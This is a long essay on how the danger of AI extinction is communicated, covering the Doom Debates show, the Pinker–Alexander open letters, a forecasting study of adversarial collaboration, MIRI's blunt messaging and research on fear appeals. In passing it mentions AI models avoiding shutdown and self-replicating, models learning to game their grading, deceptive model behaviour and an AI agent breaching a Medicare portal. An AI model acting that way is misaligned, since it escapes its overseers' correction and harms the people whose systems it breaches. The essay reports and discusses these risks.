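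The other experiment went badly. An anonymous X user, described as the director of an AI lab, offered Yudkowsky $10,000 for a debate and put the money in escrow before the recording in early May 2026. *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (Shapira, 2026) explained the fee as a way for challengers to show they were serious. The idea is sensible in principle, because a well-known person can't debate everyone who asks, and choosing opponents by fame would exclude unknown people with good arguments.

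But a fee shows only that the challenger wants the event, not why. According to a commenter on the blog defenderofthebasic, this one paid hoping to gain a legal hold over Yudkowsky's statements, on a theory of "trade libel", and never meant to hold a real debate. *Please be serious*, a post by a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, described the opponent interrupting, yelling and swearing. It also blamed Yudkowsky for accepting such an opponent and for wearing a steampunk costume, and asked him to stop making public appearances. One bad evening is too little evidence for that request, but the underlying point is sound, because the people on stage affect how respectable a subject seems, and a heckler can make it look ridiculous.

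Shapira hosted the event on a personal channel and told viewers it was not part of Doom Debates, but *Please be serious* calls it a Doom Debates podcast. Shapira doesn't seem to have been discouraged, and later offered to devote a whole episode to anyone who paid $10,000, under the "same rules as Eliezer".

### Whether debates find the truth

Conjecture tried careful, moderated exchanges between experts before it turned to public debate. It then made a standing offer to debate AI risk in good faith with anyone, preferably live on YouTube or Twitch. Because it could not accept every request, it gave priority to people with more reach or prominence. It suggested broad topics, such as whether extinction is the default outcome and whether a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence is feasible. As examples, it cited a debate between its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and the software investor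 Joseph Jacks, and one between Hanson and Tallinn on whether to pause AI research.

One commenter was "pretty disappointed" by the offer. The commenter thought public debates "very rarely converge towards truth", because many things that sound good on stage fail under careful analysis and speakers are under pressure to say what will impress the audience. The commenter objected to this format but not to communicating with the public.

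Shapira's account of the show's origins provides evidence for this. After Yudkowsky debated Hotz, a number of people thought Hotz had won. A couple of weeks later Shapira debated Hotz, defending much the same position as Yudkowsky, and people told Shapira that Hotz had lost. These were online remarks, not a count, and Shapira may have used better arguments. Still, the facts about AI had not changed in two weeks, so the verdict changed mostly because a different person was making the case. More time doesn't guarantee agreement either. Shapira and Hanson talked for two hours, and *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (Shapira) reports that they uncovered some of their cruxes, "though by no means all", and ended about as far apart as they began.

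The best reply to this objection is that, for most people, the alternative to a debate is an interview in which nobody pushes back, rather than a careful written exchange. Hardly anyone outside the field read Conjecture's written exchanges, and Conjecture made its offer partly because the conversation "should become much broader" as the risk became mainstream. Debates also leave a record. If a claim sounded good on stage but careful analysis later shows it was wrong, the speaker will have trouble denying having made it.

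I would put the balance this way, if the question were only whether to hold debates: the reply is good enough.

It gives much weaker support to the claim that debates spread truth. They would do so only if viewers saw the later analysis as well as the debate, and a good performance usually reaches more people than a correction.

### Who changes their mind, and who sees it

Shapira's best-known success is Michael Levitt, a Stanford computational biologist who won a Nobel Prize in 2013. Levitt came on Shapira's show as an optimist. According to Shapira's own description of the episode, *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* (Shapira, 2025), Levitt admitted on air that he had not thought of the counterarguments before, and changed his view during the recording. Shapira calls this "EXTREMELY rare".

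Viewers who assumed that eminent scientists had looked into the danger and found nothing could reasonably learn from Levitt's change of mind that at least one of them hadn't looked into it. But his change of mind is weaker evidence about whether the argument is right. It shows that the argument can move an intelligent person who is new to it, much as Wilson's three-minute texts seemed to. Hanson, who has known the argument since 2008, remains unpersuaded.

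Two other guests raised their estimates, though debate explains at most part of the increases. Liam Robins, a college student, more than doubled his published P(doom) of 3.38%, to about 8%, during an episode. Shapira calls the increase huge. The episode's notes attribute one change to an Anthropic paper on deceptive behavior in models. Smith's estimate rose tenfold between two appearances, but he had already explained the change on his blog, and the show notes list the arrival of AI agents among the reasons.

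Smith also used his second appearance, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (Shapira, 2026), to attack the host. He called Shapira's and Yudkowsky's record of getting safety policy adopted "nil" and accused them of addressing Washington as if it were a LessWrong discussion. Events had brought Smith closer to Shapira's view, but he still thought Shapira was advocating for it badly. Members of Congress started calling for action six months later, but they were reacting to Coxon's resignation.

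No one knows whether any guest's change of mind also changes viewers' minds. Shapira's figures cover hours and downloads, not opinions. Asking viewers for their P(doom) before and after an episode would be an easy first step, although it would cover only those who chose to watch and stayed to the end.

The larger difficulty is getting people to watch. People who have never heard of the risk are unlikely to click on something called Doom Debates. The unconvinced are more likely to watch, particularly if they already follow the guest. The political streamer Destiny told Shapira that he had no strong position on AI doom. After his episode, his fans wanted a debate of their own, which became another episode. Some of them had presumably never gone looking for the subject. But Shapira thinks people on X are harder to reach now than when ChatGPT was new, because they have settled into their positions.

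The show offers little beyond company to people who are convinced but inactive. When one of the video makers asked what viewers should do, Shapira suggested writing to Congress, joining a protest, talking to friends and sharing the show, but admitted to not knowing which action mattered most. That answer is honest, but it does little to help people who already feel helpless.

The audience at LessOnline was even further from indifferent. Speakers used "foom", "singleton" (a single power strong enough to control all its rivals) and "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without explaining them, and the audience apparently followed. A couple of weeks later, Peter Clarke, one of the challengers, interviewed Shapira on his own show. Doom Debates also spends some of its marketing money sponsoring the conference. The sponsorship makes sense as a way to find donors, guests and capable opponents, and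 the session did test Shapira's arguments, but it mostly reached people who had been discussing the subject for years.

Shapira probably reaches more outsiders as a guest on other people's programs, such as the talk show *Dr. Phil* and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. In March 2026 the journalist Claire Berlinski invited Shapira to a weekly symposium for readers of her newsletter, *The Cosmopolitan Globalist*, who had not signed up for a show about doom. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends* (Shapira, 2026), these readers raised energy limits, rivalry with China and whether a superintelligence would have morals. The session ended with a discussion of doom fatigue and why people don't act.

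## The case for joint inquiry instead of staged debate

Most of Shapira's invitations fail, and the public seldom hears why. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, did explain why he turned down a challenge from Alexander in September 2026. Over the next two months, the two argued in open letters about whether AI could kill everyone and whether a staged debate was a suitable way to discuss it. Pinker's objections sum up what many people dislike about debates. The best evidence on the main alternative, adversarial collaboration, comes from 22 people who tried it for eight weeks in 2023.

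### From a challenge to a 52-minute essay

On September 20, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend that position in public against someone who would push back. Alexander, who had never debated in public, offered to be that person "anywhere, anytime". Pinker took this to mean a formal debate with an audience vote and money on the result.

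Six days later, Pinker (2026) refused in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette. He chose to "delope", a duelist's word for firing into the ground. He praised Alexander's integrity, apologized for any accidental offense and said he had attacked ideas rather than people, though he still considered most doom scenarios preposterous. He also gave four arguments against the danger and suggested that talk of doom may backfire.

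Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, appeared on Astral Codex Ten on October 6, 2026. He agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He then set out to answer the four arguments and afterward to impugn Pinker's honor.

On November 23, Pinker (2026) replied with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that Quillette estimates takes 52 minutes to read. He repeated that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. He took his first heading, "Really? Really?", from Alexander, who had imagined reading Pinker's sentences aloud on stage and asking that after each one.

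### Pinker's four objections

Pinker's first complaint was that a debate reduces a complex issue to two sides. That is true of an Oxford-style debate. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judges the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand and notes that both men think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. Robbins adds that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. An audience voting on a single motion about whether AI will kill everyone would have learned none of this. The problem is the motion, which organizers could replace with several questions that ask for probabilities.

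Pinker might not like that much better, since Robbins quotes him dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes a more precise criticism in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, which a single probability describes badly. A moderator could address this criticism by asking each speaker for a lower and an upper figure.

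Debates also reward what Pinker calls "zingers and gotchas". In his only debate of this kind, he and the writer Matt Ridley beat Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, though he says Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Written rounds give people time to check a claim before they answer it, and a personal insult would look out of place in writing.

Writing doesn't get rid of gotchas, though. Right after giving Alexander's odds of extinction, Pinker turned to "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, and remarked that its authors' most likely year was about six weeks away. But in the passage he had quoted a few paragraphs earlier, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so 2027 can't be the scenario's date for extinction. A live opponent might have pointed this out at once. Some gotchas are also useful, like the question that exposed a gap in Shapira's argument at LessOnline.

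What Pinker calls the psychology of dominance is harder to fix. Speakers on a stage lose face if they concede a point, so they have a reason not to, even when they privately agree. Arguing by letter instead did little to help. Pinker compared the challenge to a duel, Alexander called Pinker's public writing dishonorable, and Robbins kept score, with Pinker ahead by two and a half points to one. A more reliable remedy is to argue in private, where people lose less face by conceding. The objection therefore applies to nearly any public argument between well-known people, and anyone who accepts it in full has to give up most of the audience. The full objection is probably too strong, since Levitt did change his mind on camera.

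Pinker's remaining objection, that the result depends on who attends, is the easiest to answer. Organizers can invite a random sample of the public or not hold a vote. Pinker suggested betting on predictions people can check instead of on how many listeners a speaker wins over. That is sensible, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the two sides would first have to agree on an earlier event that should make one of them more worried or the other less.

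### Holding a public figure to their words

Alexander defended debating by saying he had never meant it as a way to find the truth. He joked that he had proposed a debate because California law forbids challenging people to duels. He wanted to confront Pinker with Pinker's own statements in real time and watch him try to reconcile them with his standing as a leading public intellectual.

A person may be entitled to refuse a debate because it is a poor research method, but still owe the public some defense of a claim they keep repeating. This is a serious argument, and it is close to Shapira's complaint about podcast guests whom nobody challenges.

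But Alexander achieved much of what he wanted by writing. He went back to their 2022 dispute over whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to the two already on a table. He quotes Pinker guessing that larger models would not, and then doubting in 2023 that the technology would "improve exponentially". He then points out that GPT-4 could do the sum, and that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Readers can follow his links and dates, which they couldn't do as listeners in a hall, so a letter is probably better than a debate for showing that someone's predictions were wrong.

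Live debate is better at forcing an answer. Pinker took almost seven weeks to respond and could choose which points to take up, whereas a live audience notices when a speaker avoids a question. This pressure matters most when the question is short and the speaker would rather not answer it. It helps much less with a question like whether intelligence is a single quantity, on which Alexander cited studies of rats, primates and birds that no opponent could evaluate on the spot.

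### What the letters achieved

The two men agreed most clearly on the weakness of live debate. Their letters made some common ground on AI easier to see, but neither reported changing his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker complaining that people worried about AI start from a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". He was still arguing against them on November 27, 2026, four days after his long essay, in Shermer's (2026) podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

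A private e-mail discussion of the same questions with Pinker did have some effect on Hanania, who published it in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* and reported that it and an interview with Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". His honor was not at stake, which may have made it easier for him to change his mind. He had also just written an article about diminishing returns to intelligence, so Pinker and Hanson may mainly have moved him further in a direction he was already going.

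The letters probably reached few readers who were new to the subject. Quillette published *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) two days before Pinker's first letter and *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) two days after Alexander's reply, so its regular readers were hearing Pinker's side anyway. Alexander's letter had 366 likes and 193 comments after about a day, but it appeared on a blog whose readers had followed arguments about AI for years. Each man quoted the other, so both audiences saw at least some of the opposing case in its author's words. As for everyone else, Robbins wrote that the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and had little idea what they were quarreling about.

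A live debate would almost certainly have had a larger audience. Alexander reported receiving many offers from podcasters and debating societies within days of the challenge, and Pinker also noticed that many people were eager to host.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The letters were mostly civil, but each writer was still trying to win. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides work together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this on AI risk after persuasion had failed in its 2022 tournament. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments.

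When those results came out in 2023, Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. By then the institute had run a project that tested this explanation. It published the results in March 2024, along with a summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024).

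*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of its members.

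The skeptics first read a series of essays that makes the case for worrying. Both groups then argued on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

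The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined that as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over a large human population would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
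|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, nearly all of it because concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Even that overstates what the discussions achieved. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, which doesn't suggest less worry about AI. The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move either way.

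Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. This is useful to know because people with strong views about AI often assume that their opponents haven't understood them. But the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and most had probably thought about forecasting or AI for years. Newcomers such as Wilson's readers might have changed their views more.

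### How two people look for a double crux

A double crux is a single question whose answer could change how worried either person is. Suppose Priya puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Carl puts it at 1%. One answer would make Carl more worried, and the opposite answer would make Priya less worried.

Carl says that machines don't want anything. Priya asks whether he would worry more if AI solved every open problem in mathematics. "No," says Carl. "It would still be a calculator." Progress in mathematics is therefore not a crux for him, even if Priya finds it impressive. He asks what would reassure her. "A reliable way to check a model's goals," she says. "Would that matter to you?" It wouldn't matter to Carl, who never expected the goals to be a problem, so it is a crux only for Priya.

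Priya tries again. "Suppose independent testers found that a model could copy itself to other computers, get money and avoid shutdown." Carl admits that this would bother him. "What if they keep looking until 2030 and never find it?" he asks. "Then I'd worry less," says Priya, "because I'd expect it to have turned up by then." They have found a double crux, though they still need to settle who does the testing and whether a result counts if the testers told the model to do these things.

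Even a good double crux can leave most of a disagreement in place. Suppose Priya thinks the testers have an 80% chance of finding these abilities, and would raise her forecast to 27% if they did and lower it to 17% if they didn't. If her beliefs are consistent, her current forecast is the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, which comes to 25%. Carl gives the finding a 20% chance and would move to 4% if the testers found the abilities and 0.25% if they didn't, so his current forecast is 1%. The two are 24 points apart today. They would be 23 points apart after a positive result, because both would become more worried, and about 17 apart after a negative one.

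### The cruxes they found

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on the four most promising. The researchers scored each question by how much its answer should move a person's forecast, taking into account how likely each answer was.

One of the best questions, essentially Priya's, was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar testing organization would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The search for such questions took 22 people two months.

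Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research. The skeptics cared about new lethal technologies and about demonstrations that AI was seeking power in harmful ways. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy and many measures of its abilities were weak cruxes. A debater who spends an hour proving that AI is improving fast may therefore not change such a skeptic's mind.

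The two groups were closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450.

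This disagreement reflected different habits of thought. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with several steps for much the same reason Pinker had given in 2023. Such arguments found more trust among the concerned group, who started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. No test due by 2030 is likely to settle which habit is better.

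Two findings could still be useful outside the study. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. This fits the reaction to Coxon's resignation, when readers had little to go on except who was alarmed. Several skeptics also considered their own low estimates worrying. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." People may therefore be able to agree on precautions even if their estimates of the risk remain twenty percentage points apart.

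### Later tests of the method

The study is now more than three years old, and AI has improved faster than many participants would have guessed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. An unsigned web page, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes a September 2025 follow-up which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that had since occurred. The 2023 results suggest that errors like these may not raise the skeptics' estimates of the risk by much, since the skeptics' view seldom depended on progress in AI's abilities.

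Real incidents also show why people should specify a crux in advance. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal in 2026, Korman concluded that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. Someone already afraid of AI could see the same breach as a step toward losing control of it. If both had written down beforehand what kinds of breach would change their minds, at least one of them would have found it harder to treat this one as confirmation.

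Adversarial collaboration has a better record in fields where opponents can run an experiment. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as opposing scientists designing decisive tests together. Bowes and colleagues used this method in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), which reports two studies with 6,181 people that tested three rival hypotheses about politics and unwillingness to update on evidence. Nobody can run such a test on human extinction, so the participants in 2023 had to settle for forecasts.

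Few scientists give up their theories, even when experiments can test them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their own collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated, often because the results had shown the conditions under which each side's theory held. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how open-minded people were. Even so, they make the small shift in views on AI risk look fairly normal.

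### Inquiry without an audience

*Why They Disagree* (2025) tries to give bystanders the results of joint inquiry without requiring experts to take part. It uses an algorithm to extract the main arguments about AI risk from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and identify the question each dispute depends on. Like the 2023 study, it finds that people disagree mostly about causes and predictions, and less about morals. If this works as described, a bystander could learn much of what the 22 participants learned with a small fraction of the effort. But most indifferent people don't want an analysis of the arguments in the first place.

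The same limit applies to the collaboration itself. The institute designed it to help 22 people understand one another, and it partly succeeded. The participants talked in private and appeared in the published report only under aliases, which probably made it easier to be candid but gave outsiders no familiar person to follow or trust. The collaboration also took perhaps 1,200 hours of the participants' time, if the medians are typical, and nobody could ask that of a person who doesn't care about the subject. Broadcasting the calls might attract some viewers, but it would bring back the fear of losing face in public.

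## Stating the danger plainly, and what research says about fear

In a joint inquiry, the audience has to follow careful disagreements between experts, which is a lot to expect of anyone who doesn't care about the subject. A warning is much easier to follow. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tells people outright that superintelligent AI will kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building it. Critics think such warnings make people give up or stop listening. Psychologists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly with health warnings. Their results suggest that frightening messages usually persuade a little, and persuade more when people also hear what they can do about the danger.

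People who worked on AI safety used to avoid stating the danger plainly. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a blog post that defended them against Pinker, reported that "doom-mongering was the last thing they wanted". In 2024, MIRI decided that this caution had been a mistake.

### Why MIRI won't soften the message

The goal of MIRI's communications strategy (2024) is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians usually pass laws through compromise, and MIRI fears that compromise would weaken any bill until it no longer prevented the disaster. It therefore wants politicians to understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic to save its credibility. MIRI answered that plenty of other groups already do that, often while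 agreeing with MIRI in private. It also argued that audiences can tell when somebody is managing them, and that only the full message will motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants.

The last of these reasons is the most persuasive. A worldwide halt would be enormously expensive, and nobody would agree to one to prevent plagiarism or biased hiring software, so a campaigner who wants a halt has to talk about extinction. This reasoning doesn't apply to campaigners with smaller aims. Most Americans already favor independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development, so a campaigner for standards can probably leave extinction out.

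MIRI also has a reason to state the danger plainly that doesn't depend on results. In a strategy update, MIRI calls honesty a good default. Someone who believes a listener's children are in danger arguably owes it to the listener to say so, whether or not it wins any votes.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, goes further in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) and argues that softened warnings do harm. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares writes that asking for annual reports would seem "fishy" if people really believed everyone was going to die. One of the drafters concluded instead that a slightly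 milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

He also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. This suggests that some officials are more openly worried about extinction than the people who brief them, but Soares chose the story, and he can't share the details of most such conversations.

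Senator Ted Cruz has since given Soares a better example. Soares had quoted Cruz's complaint that regulation would put the United States behind China as a sign that politicians were not hearing about extinction at all. After Coxon's resignation, Cruz himself sounded alarmed about the risk. But MIRI had been warning bluntly for years by then, so the resignation and the support from Coxon's colleagues probably did more to alarm him than blunt language did.

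### A book and three evenings in Toronto

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) states its whole message in its title. Before publication, Soares described the responses to requests for endorsements. He thought MIRI had approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People the authors could reach through a distant acquaintance, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, nearly all responded well. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and cold e-mails to celebrities got few replies.

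Soares considers this "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready for blunt talk. It shows that serious people outside the field will publicly endorse an extreme claim, which many of MIRI's advisers had doubted. It is much weaker evidence about the indifferent, because they would not have agreed to read an advance copy.

A comment on the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* put the book seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth on the hardcover list. These ranks don't measure how many copies were sold, and another commenter noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews. Soares had also asked sympathetic readers to order early to get the book onto the lists, so its position partly reflects how well organized MIRI's supporters were.

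Reviews of the book were mixed. According to the publisher, the *Guardian* and the *New Statesman* named it a book of the year, while *New Scientist*'s reviewer found it readable but rejected the argument. In *Book Review*, Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with more polished staff or a more famous spokesperson. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the majority in AI safety who are uncertain and confused, and a reader may reasonably wonder whether clarity is a virtue when most people who have studied a question lack it.

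Nine months later, very few voters in Jain's poll ranked AI as a priority, so if the authors hoped to make it one, they had not succeeded.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He gave a timeframe but, unlike MIRI, did not present the outcome as certain. Christiano is hard to dismiss as an outsider because he developed the method of training AI from human feedback and later served as technical director of the US government's AI Safety Institute. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

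AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) lists one evening on alignment, one on keeping control of AI that improves itself, and a last one on governing AI through scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation. Each evening needed its own ticket, and anyone who came only on Monday heard about the danger and the research but probably missed most of what governments could do. The panels included AI executives from two sponsors, the insurer Manulife and the telephone company TELUS. Their involvement may have brought in some businesspeople who would never read a book by Yudkowsky, although those people still had to choose to come.

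### Pinker's case against doom talk

Pinker's first letter to Alexander ran under the line "doomerism may be counterproductive". He had made the argument more fully in a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. There he warned that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He wrote that fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi weapons justified the invasion of 2003.

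This objection is stronger than people who worry about AI usually admit. A government that comes to believe in superintelligence may conclude that it has to keep building to get there before China does, as many of Trump's voters already seemed to think in POLITICO's September poll. MIRI tries to prevent this by saying that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, but a politician could easily accept that superintelligence would be powerful and ignore the warning that nobody could control it.

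Pinker also argues that people can only worry about so much, and that exotic dangers make real ones such as climate change seem less urgent. That is plausible in principle, but an issue that so few voters rank highly can't be drawing much worry away from others.

Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger because people who think humanity is doomed may see no reason to make sacrifices. His main evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looks grim and so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Pinker leaves out another result that Randle and Eckersley (2015), who ran the survey, reported in *Public Perceptions of Future Threats to Humanity*. Almost 80% of all respondents agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of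 life to create a better future, while about half agreed with the fatalistic statement, so roughly three in ten or more must have agreed with both. The same person can evidently be gloomy and want change, and a single survey can't show whether gloom causes either response.

In an interview for McGill News' *It's not as bad as you think*, Pinker added that gloom can lead to radicalism, because people who think institutions are beyond reform become open to calls to burn them down. He was talking about bad news in general, but someone who expects everyone to die within ten years might well decide that ordinary politics is too slow.

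The usual reply is that a warning can be both depressing and true. A response to Pinker in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) argues that people who don't recognize a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it. Pinker accepts that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, so his argument depends on his view that AI extinction resembles the Y2K bug, the date error that experts expected to crash computers on January 1, 2000. The world spent about $100 billion preparing for it, and countries that had prepared very little were fine too. Someone who shares Pinker's view has good reason to object to the warnings, but someone who puts the risk at 20% would accept a lot of gloom to reduce it slightly.

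That reply doesn't settle whether the warnings work, though, because even a true warning can leave people less safe if fear makes them less likely to act.

Some people who worry about AI think repeated alarm can do harm. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a LessWrong post, suggests that people should seriously reconsider the focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in 2025. Valentine compares the talk of danger to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising but never gets higher. Christiano's three years end in late 2029. An uneventful 2029 would be only weak evidence against him, because he spoke of a risk, but people who remember the date may overlook that.

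### Believing a frightening claim and using fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. Christiano's statement would frighten most people who believed it, but that doesn't make it a scare tactic, since he may have been reporting what he thinks. If the statement fails to persuade people, a speaker who uses fear as a technique will switch to a bigger number or a closer date without new evidence, which a speaker reporting a belief would not do.

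Critics such as Ball who blame the industry for the warnings treat them as a tactic, while the evidence Alexander collected in reply suggests that the people giving the warnings believe them. MIRI has both motives. It is blunt because it thinks this is honest and because it thinks bluntness "has the best chance of real success". The two reasons are compatible, but the second is a prediction, which evidence could contradict.

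An honest speaker can't make the threat sound larger or smaller to suit the audience, but can choose what to say after describing it. Most of what speakers can learn from research on fear is about what to say next.

### How a frightening message works

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model. In this model, listeners first judge how bad a threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they stop thinking about the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear prompts them to judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

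In Witte's model, listeners who see a large threat and a useful response to it try to control the danger, so they accept the message and act on it. Those who see a large threat but no useful response try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or accusing the speaker of manipulating them. Listeners can shift from the first reaction to the second if the threat comes to seem larger while the available response seems no more useful. The model therefore implies that making a message more frightening can sometimes make it less effective.

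The model fits the three kinds of indifference fairly well. People who are unaware of the danger or unconvinced by it never get past the first judgment, and a plain warning might help them do so. People who believe in the danger but do nothing may be stuck at the second, in which case repeating the warning would be useless or harmful.

### What the experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined most of the research in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 248 samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 people in total. On average, a frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behavior toward the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with a less frightening message or none. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the frightening message would be more favorable to the recommendation about 58% of the time, compared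 with 50% if the message had no effect.

Frightening messages that included a statement about efficacy were about twice as effective as those that didn't, with effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21. Messages that recommended a one-time action were more effective than those that recommended a repeated behavior. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

Even messages without an efficacy statement had a small positive effect, which does not fit well with Pinker's view or with part of Witte's model. *Threatening Communication* (2013), an earlier review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, was less encouraging. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured actual behavior. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behavior only if efficacy was high.

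Six studies is a small number, but the two reviews are compatible if fear alone can change opinions while action also requires efficacy. Changing opinions would be useful among the unconvinced, but would do little for people who are already convinced yet unmoved.

Most of these experiments concerned health, where the person who acts usually gets the benefit. A vaccination protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, whereas a call to a senator about AI protects nobody unless many other people call and the government then does something useful. It is therefore harder to offer people an effective response to AI than to almost any other danger in the meta-analysis, and the averages may overstate the effect a warning about AI could have.

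Climate change is a closer comparison. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found that dramatic images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but left many feeling helpless or remote from it. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended either with disaster or with possible solutions. The dire ending increased skepticism among students who believed strongly that the world is just, apparently because undeserved mass suffering contradicted that belief. This is evidence that dire warnings can backfire, but it comes from part of a small sample.

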